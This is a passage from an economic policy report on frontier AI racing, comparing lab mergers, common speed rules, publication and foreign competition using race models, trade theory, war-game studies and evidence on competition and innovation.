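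Gan repeats the exercise with a 25 percent risk at full speed, a figure from a 2022 forecast of AI takeover by the group Samotsvety. A common rule lowers that risk to 3.8 percent. The contest accounts for 69 percent of the difference if it is removed first and 20 percent if it is removed second, averaging 44 percent. These shares imply a risk of about 10 percent without the contest and about 8 percent without the hazard externality, so the liability approach now does slightly better. A government that thinks AI is less dangerous therefore has less reason to concentrate on the prize.

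### What the results depend on

Gan took the 75 percent risk and the 18-month takeoff not from data but from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group offered the numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe. Its example also had three companies, and a system of official risk limits that lowered the risk to 40 percent. Gan used the 40 percent figure to set the value of safety research.

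The 50 percent research share, another input, is at least plausible. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites estimates that research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. For Anthropic, Epoch AI puts 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for serving models, which makes the research share about 60 percent. Anthropic's own accounts show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, which include free users and internal use as well as research.

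A harder problem is how the model explains the 50 percent. Gan chooses κ so that three racing labs will pick that share. Discounting and the hazard externality supply 0.75 percent of the 8.3 percent hurdle, and the contest must supply the rest. Gan acknowledges that this calibration largely determines the contest's part of the hurdle. Any other reason for hurrying, such as impatient investors or fear of a Chinese lab, would therefore count as domestic competition. Merging American labs would do little to reduce haste caused by foreign competition.

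The labs may also think the danger is smaller than Gan assumes. If the risk at full speed were 10 percent, one more month of delay would be worth 0.63 percent at a 50 percent research share. That is less than the 0.75 percent from discounting and the hazard externality, so the labs would raise the share past 50 percent even without a contest. The calibration fails if the risk is below about 11.8 percent. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent, but argues that the risk in a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates.

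The calibration also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. The same total danger then falls in less time, so each extra month of exposure adds more risk and slowing down is worth less. This is a problem because the median forecasts that Gan cites range from 9 to 18 months. Keeping κ at 0.075 avoids the problem, and three labs then race at 95 percent research in a 9-month or 12-month takeoff. With a 36-month takeoff and a new value for κ, the main results hardly change. A common rule lowers the risk from 75 to 4 percent, and the contest accounts for an average of 69 percent of the difference.

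Gan also assumes that each added lab brings its own compute, whereas in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more firms divide a fixed pool of resources. Removing one of Gan's labs is therefore more like closing it than merging it with another. This makes little difference for a merger from three labs to two, because speed depends on the amount of compute in research and the payoff ignores revenue from customers. If nothing else changed, a merged lab with twice the compute would put half as large a share of it into research and go at the same speed, so the risk would still be 53 percent.

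The difference matters more when the number of labs goes up. Gan does not divide the compute of three labs among four or five, but if we do so using the formulas, each lab has too little compute to go as fast as it wants, even if it puts 95 percent of it into research. The risk would be between 75 and 79 percent, hardly more than with three labs. Much of the extra risk from a fourth or fifth lab in Gan's table therefore comes from the compute it brings.

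Gan's table also assumes that another lab adds no danger by itself. At a given research share, the industry's hazard is the same for two labs as for five. This isolates the effect of competition, but it is hard to believe if each lab has a system that might escape control. Gan therefore tries a version in which every lab carries a fixed hazard, equal to a third of the three-lab total. The stopping point becomes

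V = 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)π

This gives hurdles of 0.75 percent for one lab, 7.5 for two, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. The hurdle falls after three because the share of its own hazard that a lab counts stops shrinking as more labs join, while the prize shrinks relative to the industry's value. Five labs put the same share of compute into research as two, between 25 and 50 percent.

Total danger still rises with the number of labs in every case Gan calculates, from one lab to five, even where adding labs makes each one more careful. Five labs have the same hurdle as two, so they produce two and a half times the hazard. Gan's figures imply a risk of 51 to 60 percent with two labs and 83 to 90 percent with five.

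Each lab in this model also picks one research share and keeps it for the whole period, so it can't slow down after a warning or react to a rival's lead. The common rule is based only on what the labs themselves could lose. A government would also count the risk to everyone else's lives and property, which is a reason to go slower, and the benefits of better AI to customers, which are a reason to go faster.

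### Publishing every finding

One remedy in the model is for every lab to publish its capability findings immediately, which requires neither a merger nor a limit on research. All the labs would then work from the same frontier and finish at the same time. Gan calls this the ideal form of open source. Because no lab could get ahead, research would not improve any lab's chance of winning the prize.

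Publication also removes the hazard externality. When one of three labs does more research, the shared frontier moves a third as far as if all three had done so. The reduction in the lab's own wait and the increase in the danger it faces are also a third as large. Its gain and loss are therefore in the same proportion as the industry's, so it stops at V = r, as it would under a common rule. Research falls to an average of 0.06 percent of compute, compared with 0.33 percent if the contest ended but the labs kept separate frontiers.

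This works only if publication is complete and immediate. Labs can still get ahead with research they keep private, and a delay before publication gives the lab that made a discovery a head start. The best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). At Gan's value of κ, a four-month head start would raise a lab's odds against a rival by about 35 percent. Releasing a finished model also reveals much less than publishing the research behind it.

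Foreign access is a more serious obstacle for a country that wants to keep its lead. Chinese labs can also read findings that are open to every American lab, unless the government finds a way to share them only at home. In a companion model, Gan finds that even without publication, a foreign rival six months behind would overtake the domestic labs after about 13.6 months if those labs followed the 0.06 percent rule. A rival that could read all their research would presumably need less time.

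The AI Futures Project thinks much of China's progress already comes from copying the abilities of American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. It supports publishing all AI research as part of an international agreement, but thinks this is less attractive if the United States does it alone. How much less attractive depends on whether Chinese companies would steal unpublished research anyway. It recommends that labs publish their safety research and keep most capability research private under a purely American policy.

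## What changes when a foreign rival is in the race

Merging a country's labs ends the competition among them, but the merged lab still faces a foreign rival. If that rival is far behind, the merger removes most of the pressure to hurry, because most of it came from other labs at home. If the rival is level or ahead, more of the pressure remains. The rival may also respond to the merger, for example by merging its own labs, and that response could matter more than the original merger.

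### How much pressure a merger removes

The following example is original to this report. Suppose several equally fast labs at home race one foreign lab, and each lab's chance of finishing first is its share of all the labs' combined speed. If three home labs have a combined speed of 100 and the foreign lab has a speed of 25, each home lab has about a 27 percent chance of winning and the foreign lab has a 20 percent chance.

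When a lab goes slightly faster, its chance of winning rises by the combined speed of its competitors divided by the square of the total speed. For one of the n home labs, the gain per unit of speed is

[(n − 1)X/n + z] / (X + z)²

where (n − 1)X/n is the speed of the other home labs. If all the home labs merge and keep the same total speed, the foreign lab is their only competitor, and the gain falls to

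z / (X + z)²

The pressure before the merger, as a multiple of the pressure after it, is therefore

1 + (n − 1)X/(nz)

The table gives this ratio for three home labs, along with the share of the pressure that a merger removes.

| Foreign lab's speed | Foreign lab's chance of winning | Pressure on one of three labs compared with a single lab | Removed by merging three into two | Removed by merging three into one |
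|---|---|---|---|---|
| X/4 | 20% | 3.67 times | 18% | 73% |
| X | 50% | 1.67 times | 10% | 40% |
| 4X | 80% | 1.17 times | 4% | 14% |

A merger into one lab removes nearly three quarters of the pressure when the home country is far ahead, but only about a seventh when it is far behind. A merger from three labs to two removes little of it in either case.

A speed rule shared by all the home labs has the same effect here as the full merger. The chance that some home lab wins is X/(X + z). A regulator who cares only about that chance has a marginal gain from speed of z/(X + z)², the same as a merged lab's. Foreign competition limits what either policy can achieve, so it is not in itself a reason to prefer a merger.

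Slowing down also brings back some of the pressure to go faster. If the home side has a combined speed of 100 and the foreign rival has a speed of 25, one more unit of speed raises each of three home labs' chance of winning by 0.59 percentage points, but a merged lab's by only 0.16. If the merged lab slowed to 50, its chance of winning would fall from 80 to 67 percent, and the gain from one more unit would rise to 0.44 points. A government that fears a foreign victory would have to decide whether the slower pace was worth the 13-point drop in its lab's chance of winning.

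This example leaves out disasters. A merged lab would bear the losses of all the labs it replaced, as in the one-country models, so it should be more careful than the table suggests, although it would still ignore the harm to other countries. The example also leaves out any resources the labs gain by pooling. If pooling raised the home speed from 100 to 125, one more unit would add only about 0.11 points, so the merged lab would have even less reason to rush.

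The foreign lab doesn't react in the example, either. If it doubled its speed from 25 to 50 after the merger, the home country's chance would fall to 67 percent, and one more unit of home speed would add 0.22 percentage points to that chance instead of 0.16. But if the foreign lab were already ahead and sped up further, the pressure at home to speed up would fall, because catching up would look hopeless. Real people may not behave this way, since participants in the experiment on falling behind took more risks when they were losing.

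Merging the labs into a state project may also change how much winning matters to the people running it. A private lab wants to beat all its competitors and may not care much which country they come from. The managers of a state project would probably see a foreign victory as a national defeat. If the two countries are level, a state project that values winning 1.67 times as much as each private lab did will be under as much pressure as before the merger. If the foreign rival is four times as fast, the state project only needs to value winning 1.17 times as much for the pressure to stay the same.

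### Lessons from strategic trade theory

Since the early 1980s, economists working on strategic trade theory have studied a related problem, which is when a government should help or restrain its own firms as they compete with foreign firms for export profits. *Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry* (Brander and Spencer, 1984) shows that an export subsidy can make a country richer. In the basic case, one home firm and one foreign firm sell the same good in a third country, and each decides how much to produce. If the home government commits to a subsidy beforehand, the home firm produces more, the foreign firm produces less, and the home firm's extra profit can exceed the cost of the subsidy.

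Several home firms also take sales from one another, and their competition lowers the price that foreigners pay. *Optimal Trade and Industrial Policy Under Oligopoly* (Eaton and Grossman, 1983) reports a result from *International Trade Policy for Oligopolistic Industries* (Dixit, 1984) that the subsidy is still the best policy with more than one home firm, but only if there are not too many.

A simple calculation shows where the limit comes from. Suppose each unit of a good costs 10 to make and sells for 130 minus the total number of units sold, and all the customers are in a third country. One foreign firm competes with one or more home firms, and each firm chooses the output that maximises its own profit, taking the others' output as given.

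| Home firms | Output of each firm | Combined home profit without a policy | Best policy per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 40 | 1,600 | Subsidy of 30 |
| Two | 30 | 1,800 | None |
| Three | 24 | 1,728 | Tax of 10 |
| Four | 20 | 1,600 | Tax of 15 |

In every row, the best policy brings home exports to 60 units and the country's gain to 1,800, after counting the cost of the subsidy or the revenue from the tax. Without a policy, a single firm exports only 40 units because it does not allow for the foreign firm exporting less when it exports more. Two firms happen to export 60, while three export 72 and compete away some of the profit.

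Merging the three firms into one would therefore lower the country's profit unless the government also paid a subsidy. Either merging them into two or taxing all three would raise it to 1,800. The tax is the trade equivalent of a common rule because every home firm holds back and all three stay in business.

These results assume that the foreign firm retreats when the home firms expand. Eaton and Grossman show that the advice can reverse if the foreign firm does not retreat. When firms compete on price, a foreign firm usually responds to a price cut by cutting its own price. The home country then does better if its firms are less aggressive, so the best policy is generally a tax, even with a single home firm. Eaton and Grossman also prove that if all firms correctly predict how their competitors will respond, the government should neither tax nor subsidize a single home firm, but should tax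 two or more.

In AI, whether the United States would gain from more aggressive labs depends on how China would respond. The United States could gain if China slowed down, but if China matched the American labs' speed, those labs would run greater risks without putting the country further ahead.

Strategic trade theory is only a partial guide to this problem. Eaton and Grossman's results for several home firms assume that nobody at home buys the product, but American businesses and consumers buy AI from American labs and benefit when competition lowers the price. The models also define national welfare as profits, tax revenue and gains to consumers, and they include no catastrophe that harms every country. Brander's *Strategic Trade Policy* sets aside the military meaning of "strategic", the one that worries governments most in an AI race.

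*The Sensitivity of Strategic and Corrective R&D Policy in Battles for Monopoly* (1992), a trade economics paper, models an uncertain research contest in which the winner takes the whole export market, a prize much like the one in the AI models. A government has a reason to subsidise research because this helps its firms win, but it also has a reason to tax research if more than one of its firms is in the contest. A subsidy is likely to be attractive only when there are few home firms.

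The best policy also depends on the kind of research. *The Sensitivity of Strategic and Corrective R&D Policy in Oligopolistic Industries* (Staiger and Bagwell, 1990) finds that, in markets where several firms survive, the reason to tax several home firms becomes a reason to subsidise them if research makes results more variable without improving the average. A larger training run seems closer to research that improves the average, while a bet on an untested method may mostly increase the variation. A policy that slowed both equally could therefore discourage research that the government should subsidise.

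A model of AI competition both within and between countries would need several labs in each of two countries, a prize for the winner and a disaster that harms everyone. It is unclear whether anyone has published one. Armstrong and colleagues model competing teams but don't group them by country, while more recent work on races between states treats each state as a single player.

### How a merger could change the lead

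The worked example took the foreign rival's speed as given. In practice, China's response would determine whether pooling lengthened the US lead and so gave the United States more room to slow down later. Forethought notes that China might pool its labs more quickly and efficiently than the United States.

The effect of pooling on the American lead depends on whether China also pools its labs and how much faster that makes it. Suppose American labs are 24 months from a breakthrough and Chinese labs are 31, a lead of seven months. If pooling makes the American effort 25 percent faster, it finishes in about 19 months and the lead grows to nearly 12. If China then pools its labs and also becomes 25 percent faster, the lead falls to less than six months, shorter than before either country pooled. If China instead becomes 50 percent faster, the lead falls to about a month and a half.

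If combining developers speeds up both countries by the same percentage, the lead shrinks because the gap between them has less time to grow. Both also reach the breakthrough sooner, which leaves less time for safety work. China might gain more than the United States because it has more developers to combine, or less because it has fewer advanced chips.

China could also try to slow the United States down. Forethought suggests that a centralised American project might provoke China to blockade Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made. China could also try to steal American models. A year's lead gives little advantage if a rival can copy the best model a week after training ends, so a government would have to discount its lead by the chance of a successful theft.

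Forethought's best guess is that pooling would intensify the race with China and do little to raise the chance that the United States reaches AGI first. It says it could be wrong if China lacks the computing power to respond or if the American merger proves surprisingly efficient. The note doesn't estimate how likely or how large any of these responses would be, so it gives stronger reason to doubt that pooling would lengthen the American lead than to expect that pooling would shorten it.

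Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a country's own conduct affects whether its rival races. They are replying to people who favour racing, who often treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. They also warn that if a state believes AGI would give its rival complete military superiority, it has a reason to start a war before the rival gets there. On this view, a national project built to win could create the threat it was meant to guard against. The argument is weaker if China is already racing as hard as it can, because an American merger could then do little to provoke it.

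### Close races, decisive races and secrecy

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, adapt the Oxford race model to two states. The state with the better performance, meaning its capability minus its safety level, is no longer certain to win. It only has a better chance, and the size of its advantage depends on how decisive the race is:

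chance that state 1 wins = e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

k₁ and k₂ are the performances of the two states, and m is the decisiveness. A performance lead of 0.2 gives a state a 50 percent chance of winning if m is 0, 73 percent if m is 5 and 98 percent if m is 20.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous because a small cut in safety greatly improves a state's chance of winning. In the extreme case, where the better performer always wins and both states know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is the capability gap divided by enmity, as in the Oxford model. If enmity is 0.9 and the gap is 0.3, the risk of disaster is 67 percent. If pooling doubled the gap to 0.6, the risk would fall to 33 percent, but if the rival responded by narrowing the gap to 0.1, it would rise to 89 percent. Uncertainty about China's response therefore matters for safety as well as for who wins.

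Pooling could also affect how much each side knows about the other. A secret national project would hide the products and test scores from which China can now roughly judge how good American labs are. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more information about a rival can lower or raise the danger, because states compete less when they discover a large gap between them but cut their precautions sharply when they discover they are close. In their main example, with enmity at 0.9, open knowledge of capabilities is safer than secrecy if m is below about 6, the value at which a performance lead of 0.2 wins 77 percent of the time, and more dangerous if m is higher.

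Nobody knows the value of m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low when a technology is new and nobody is sure what will work, and high when the remaining steps are clear. If they are right, secrecy would be more dangerous early in the race than near the end. A national project would have trouble acting on this because its rival also decides how much to reveal.

The history of the atomic bomb fits the idea that races become more dangerous as the path to the technology becomes clearer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it could have a bomb. It increased funding enormously and went ahead with the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller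 and some colleagues still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which their calculations had shown was unlikely.

Fear of Germany explains part of this haste. But Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, who writes that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose. If he is right, the pressure inside a national project can outlast the threat that justified it, and no formula based on the rival's speed would predict that.

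The "missile gap" of the late 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting about mass production. In 1961 the United States learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the United States might have taken a less risky course if it had known this earlier. The evidence for that is mixed, since the country kept building after 1961 and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

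Emery-Xu and colleagues give South Africa as an example of secrecy preventing a race. It built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without provoking its rivals to build their own. By contrast, the public launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957 led the United States to speed up its programme, and it launched a satellite four months later. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate their theory and did not measure the risk of an accident in any of them, so the cases show that the mechanisms are plausible but not how common they are.

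All of this assumes that only the winner's technology can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, each state is less careful because it controls only part of the risk. In the version where neither state knows its own capability and enmity is 0.9, sharing responsibility equally cuts each state's safety level to 55 percent of its original value, provided that value was below the maximum. An AI race with several labs on each side might be worse still, since each lab would control a smaller part of the risk.

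A larger lead might allow the leading country to stop, but its rival would not necessarily stop too. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each choose between pausing and racing, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Both race when they are nearly level and the harm from losing control of AI is not too great. If that harm is great enough, both pause.

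Between these extremes, under some conditions, each state will pause if it trusts the other to do so. Under other conditions, the leader pauses and the weaker state races because it sees a chance to overtake. A merger that widened the American lead could therefore make the United States more cautious without making the race safe. Roussel and colleagues treat each state as one decision-maker, so their model is closest to a contest between two national projects. A government with several private labs would first have to make them all pause, which is the purpose of a common rule.

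### Role-playing games with states and companies

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* describes Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that provides the closest thing to a record of a two-level race in progress. Three facilitators ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Each game had four teams, two playing states and two playing technology companies. In each two-year turn, the teams made policy moves and divided their research effort between projects, often in secret. A facilitator then decided what happened, sometimes by rolling dice.

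The teams usually formed national blocs. Players on the Chinese government and company teams often sat together and planned their moves without being told to. American companies generally sided with their government, but they acted without its knowledge more often than Chinese companies did, and the government often had to offer them something in return for cooperation. Towards the end, the Chinese government often nationalised its company, while the United States more often formed a partnership in which the company still decided whether to release the final system.

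Such blocs did not make the race calmer. In quite a few games, the bloc in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Late in the game, one bloc often led in AI and the other in cyber power, which allowed the weaker AI developer to steal the leader's research. The theft sometimes succeeded even when a lab and its government pooled their cyber defences. In about a third of the most recent games, competition for computing power led China to seize Taiwan's chip factories by force. This slowed AI development but did not stop it. After watching these games, the facilitators became much more worried that an AI race could lead to war.

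The facilitators nevertheless concluded that nationalisation, especially together with an international agreement, was the most effective way to solve the coordination problem. They thought China had an advantage because its companies were easier to nationalise. But players agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly in only a few games, and at least one party usually broke the agreement. No team delayed releasing its final system because of safety concerns, although the facilitators offered this choice in almost every game. Some players may have gambled because the game was about to end, a reason real governments would not have.

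These findings rest on the facilitators' judgement. The same three people helped design the game, decided the results of the players' moves and wrote the study. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. In at least 25 games, most of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, so they may have acted out what people in their field already expected of China and the United States. Each game had only two company teams, so the record also can't show whether three American labs would race harder than one.

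## Whether one firm or several advance faster

Merging a country's labs would put all their chips, researchers and findings into one effort. It would also leave no other domestic lab to take over if the merged firm's management made a bad bet. Economists have argued since the 1940s about whether large, protected firms or competing ones produce more new technology, and their theories support both answers. The evidence from other industries mostly favours competition, though none of those industries is much like frontier AI.

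### Three attempts or one large one

Suppose three labs are looking for the same breakthrough, and each would need 36 months on average to find it alone. If their attempts are independent, so that we learn nothing about the others from one lab's failure, the first success comes after about 12 months on average.

Suppose the three labs merge into one lab with three times the resources of each. Whether the merged lab is likely to succeed sooner depends on returns to scale, meaning how much a lab's monthly chance of success rises with its resources.

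| Effect of tripling a lab's resources on its monthly chance of success | Average wait with three labs | Average wait with one merged attempt | Merged attempt's chance of success within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times (square root) | 12 months | 21 months | 44% |
| 3 times (in proportion) | 12 months | 12 months | 63% |
| 5.2 times (more than in proportion) | 12 months | 7 months | 82% |

The three separate labs have a 63 percent chance of success within a year in every row. The merged attempt does better only in the last row, which might apply if the breakthrough needed a training run too large for any one lab to afford.

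This comparison overstates the advantage of separate labs if they all pursue the same approach. In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, Corrigan (2025) warns that the American industry could become a "digital monoculture", since its leading firms have spent years building ever-larger language models. If that approach stalled, progress would stall at all of them at once.

A lot of AI development is also ordinary work that every lab has to do, such as cleaning data and getting thousands of chips to run together. Gan's model treats all progress as work of this kind. At a given research share, three equal labs finish no sooner than one of them would alone, whereas a merged lab with three times the compute would go 1.7 times as fast. So with the same square-root returns, separate labs are faster when they are searching for something uncertain, and a merged lab is faster when separate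 labs would repeat each other's work.

Most projects involve both engineering and search. Suppose each lab must finish the engineering before it can start the 36-month search. With square-root returns, the merged lab finishes first on average only if the engineering would take a separate lab more than about 21 months.

A well-run merged lab could do better than this by doing the engineering once and splitting its staff into three competing teams. In theory, a single owner can always copy what three owners would have done. The economic case for rivalry therefore depends mostly on whether one management would really keep pursuing three approaches, and whether it would hurry.

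### Who gains more from an invention

Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1943 that competition can discourage invention. A firm recovers the cost of its research only if it can charge more than its production costs for a while, which it can't do if rivals copy the invention at once. Large, profitable firms can also pay for research out of their own earnings. *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021) traces the dispute that followed.

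Competition has not left the leading labs short of money so far. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026.

Kenneth Arrow gave the best-known reply to Schumpeter in 1962. Suppose an invention would bring its owner a profit of 100 a year. A firm in a competitive market that earns nothing today would gain the full 100. A monopolist that already earns 60 would gain only 40, because the new profit replaces the old one. Economists call this the replacement effect.

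The monopolist has more reason to pursue the invention if a newcomer might get it first. Suppose the monopolist would earn 100 with the invention. If the newcomer got it instead, the newcomer would earn 40 and the monopolist 30. The invention is therefore worth 70 to the monopolist and 40 to the newcomer. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made this argument in 1982. The argument applies only if there is a credible newcomer, and if a state merged all its labs, any newcomer would have to be foreign.

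The history of Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly AT&T, supports both sides. Corrigan explains that AT&T's long-distance profits gave its scientists the freedom to do the basic research behind semiconductors, lasers and solar cells. But AT&T also kept the answering machine and the speakerphone off the market because it feared they would hurt its telephone business. In 1956, an antitrust settlement forced AT&T to license its more than 7,800 patents without charge. Innovation that built on those patents then rose by 15 percent outside telecommunications.

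Competition may also make managers work harder, because they fear bankruptcy. Griffith and Van Reenen quote the economist John Hicks, who joked that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life". Even this effect can go either way in theory, since tougher competition also reduces the profit from extra effort.

### Races for a single prize

Arrow compared the value of an invention to different firms, but did not model a race to get it. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, has n identical firms that each make one payment, x, for a chance to finish first. The payment gives a firm a success rate of h(x) a year. If its rivals' combined success rate is a, the interest rate is r and the prize is worth W on the day of the discovery, the firm's expected profit is

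W × h(x) / (a + h(x) + r) − x

Each firm chooses the x that makes this as large as possible. Suppose the prize is worth 100, the interest rate is 5 percent and h(x) is 0.1√x, so that a firm that pays 9 has a success rate of 0.3 a year. Solving the model gives these results:

| Firms | Spending by each firm | Combined spending | Average wait for the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6.8 | 6.8 | 46 months |
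| Two | 12.4 | 24.9 | 17 months |
| Three | 10.8 | 32.5 | 12 months |
| Five | 7.8 | 39.0 | 9 months |

A firm with no rivals has only one reason to hurry, which is that interest makes a later discovery worth less. When a second firm joins, each spends much more than a lone firm would. Each additional firm then leads the others to spend less, because they are less likely to win, but the discovery still comes sooner. Loury shows that this drop in spending and the earlier discovery hold generally for two or more firms, provided that the firms react only mildly to changes in each other's spending.

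The race is fast but wasteful. A single owner running the same three teams would spend only 5.0 and wait 31 months. The three rivals together spend an extra 27.5 to finish 19 months earlier, which raises the present value of the prize by only 6.6. They spend much of the extra money trying to beat one another. Loury also finds that too many firms enter, because each newcomer ignores the losses its entry imposes on the others.

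This kind of waste matters less to a government that mainly wants to stay ahead of a foreign rival. It matters more if speed itself is dangerous, as in the race models with a risk of catastrophe. The merged lab has no domestic rival to beat, which makes it slower in Loury's model and safer in the race models.

The number of firms also depends on how hard they will compete after the discovery. Griffith and Van Reenen summarise a 1980 argument by Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz that firms expect lower profit margins when customers see their products as interchangeable. Fewer firms can then recover the cost of entering, and total research falls. If AI models became nearly identical, some labs might drop out without any push from the state.

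### The inverted U

If competition both encourages and discourages research, innovation might be highest at a moderate level of competition. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues looked for such a peak in *Competition and Innovation* (2005), using data on 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, between 1973 and 1994. They counted each industry's patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. They measured competition as one minus the average profit margin, so an industry with margins of 10 percent scored 0.90.

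Patenting rose with competition up to a competition score of about 0.95 and then fell, forming an upside-down U. The coefficients imply that an industry with 10 percent margins produces 64 percent as many weighted patents as one at the peak, and an industry with no profit produces 56 percent. Because a successful invention can itself reduce competition, the relationship was also estimated using external changes in competition, such as privatisations and the opening of the European single market, and its shape stayed much the same.

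In their explanation, the effect of competition on innovation depends on how close the firms are. When two firms are level, competition reduces their current profits more than it reduces the profits they would earn after pulling ahead, so each has a strong reason to innovate. A firm that has fallen behind already earns little, so competition mainly reduces its reward for catching up, and the firm may stop trying. Strong competition also leads one of two level firms to pull ahead sooner, so more industries end up with a leader and a discouraged follower.

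The three leading American labs have similar test scores, so competition should speed them up. Meta and xAI may be closer to the followers that competition discourages. All five are hard to place on the curve, though, because profit margins mean little for firms that invest so far ahead of their sales. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, more than its annual revenue rate in August.

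Later findings are mixed. Griffith and Van Reenen cite one study that found a negative relationship between competition and innovation in American data and another that found a positive one in Spain. They conclude that the inverted U has held up reasonably well, and that the relationship is positive more often than negative. Griffith co-wrote the 2005 study, so their assessment is not fully independent.

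### Sharing research without a merger

Firms that stay separate can still get some of the gains from pooling. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) models two firms that first decide how much to spend on cutting their production costs and then compete to sell the same good. If one firm's research lowers its own cost by 1, it also lowers its rival's cost by β, the spillover, which is the fraction of the improvement that leaks to the other firm.

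A firm sells more when its own cost falls and less when its rival's cost falls, and the first effect is twice as large. With straight-line demand, and suitable units, one firm's research changes the other's output by

(2β − 1) / 3

This is positive if β is above one half, so the research helps the rival on balance. A firm deciding alone ignores that benefit and does too little research, so two firms that set their research budgets together will spend more. If β is below one half, the research hurts the rival, and firms that cooperate will spend less. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin later corrected a reversed inequality in the original article, and their correction upholds both results.

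Spillovers between AI labs are probably large in the long run, since researchers change jobs and rivals can study each other's products. But a lab may still keep a discovery to itself for several months, and in a close race that head start could matter more than anything that leaks later. The model also assumes that both firms survive and keep selling, which doesn't fit a race with one winner.

Some evidence on how such cooperation works comes from Japan. *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 2002) tracked firms' patents before, during and after they took part in government-sponsored research consortia. The consortia did better when members had more to learn from each other, and somewhat worse when members sold competing products. They worked best on basic research. American AI labs have plenty to learn from each other but compete directly, so a joint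 programme in basic research looks more promising than joint work on the next flagship model.

### Domestic rivalry and Japanese exports

In *Competing At Home To Win Abroad*, Sakakibara and Porter (2001) tested the idea that Japanese industries succeeded abroad when their firms competed hard at home. Many people once credited Japan's rapid growth to state-guided cooperation between firms instead.

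They studied 77 internationally traded products. For each one, they added up the yearly changes in the leading firms' shares of the Japanese market from 1973 to 1990, counting rises and falls alike. A leader whose share went from 40 percent to 43 and then to 41 would add five points. They compared this total with Japan's share of world exports of the product in 1991–1993. Japan's export share was higher for products whose leaders' market shares changed more, particularly in industries that did a lot of research, and lower for products with trade protection. *Competition in Japan*, a later survey by Porter and Sakakibara (2004), reports that cartels were also associated with lower export shares.

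According to the survey, nine carmakers, 15 semiconductor firms and about 190 robot makers competed in Japan in the 1990s, when all three industries led the world or shared the lead. The civil aircraft industry came closest to a pooled national project. Every Japanese aircraft and engine programme since 1953 had been a collaboration, with the work divided among the partners in advance, and the industry had less than 1 percent of world exports in 1998.

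The number of firms alone did not determine whether an industry succeeded abroad. Yamaha and Kawai competed fiercely and led the world in musical instruments, while Kao and Lion shared 70 percent of the Japanese detergent market and sold almost nothing abroad. A merger that cut three labs to two might therefore do little harm if the two still competed hard, but nobody could be sure beforehand that they would.

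The study can't show that rivalry caused the exports. Industries may have asked for cartels because they were already failing, and Porter and Sakakibara themselves cite evidence that Japanese industrial policy favoured slow-growing sectors. There is also some dispute about what market-share changes measure. *Market Share Instability, Concentration, and Trade in Japanese Industries* (2005) reanalysed the same data and concluded that outside pressures explained domestic rivalry better than an industry's internal features did. However, consistent with the export result, *Competition and Productivity in Japanese Manufacturing Industries* (Okada, 2005) used separate data on about 10,000 firms from 1994 to 2000 and found faster productivity growth in more competitive industries.

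Frontier AI differs from these industries, where Japanese firms were often improving existing products and their success depended on cost and quality as well as invention. A country could win most of the world's camera exports without being first to a breakthrough. The study is therefore better evidence about selling AI around the world than about reaching a particular capability first.

### What happened after American defence firms merged

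The United States tried consolidation in defence, an industry it considers vital. When military budgets fell after the Cold War, the Pentagon encouraged its contractors to merge. The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) describes how the number of aerospace and defence prime contractors, the firms that deal directly with the Pentagon, fell from 51 to five.

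| Weapon type | US contractors in 1990 | In 1998 | In 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The number of missile and aircraft contractors did all of its falling in the first eight years, and it had not recovered by 2020 even though military spending grew strongly after 2001. New programmes are so rare that a losing bidder may be unable to keep its design staff together until the next one. A government that merged its AI labs might likewise find it hard to re-establish a second one.

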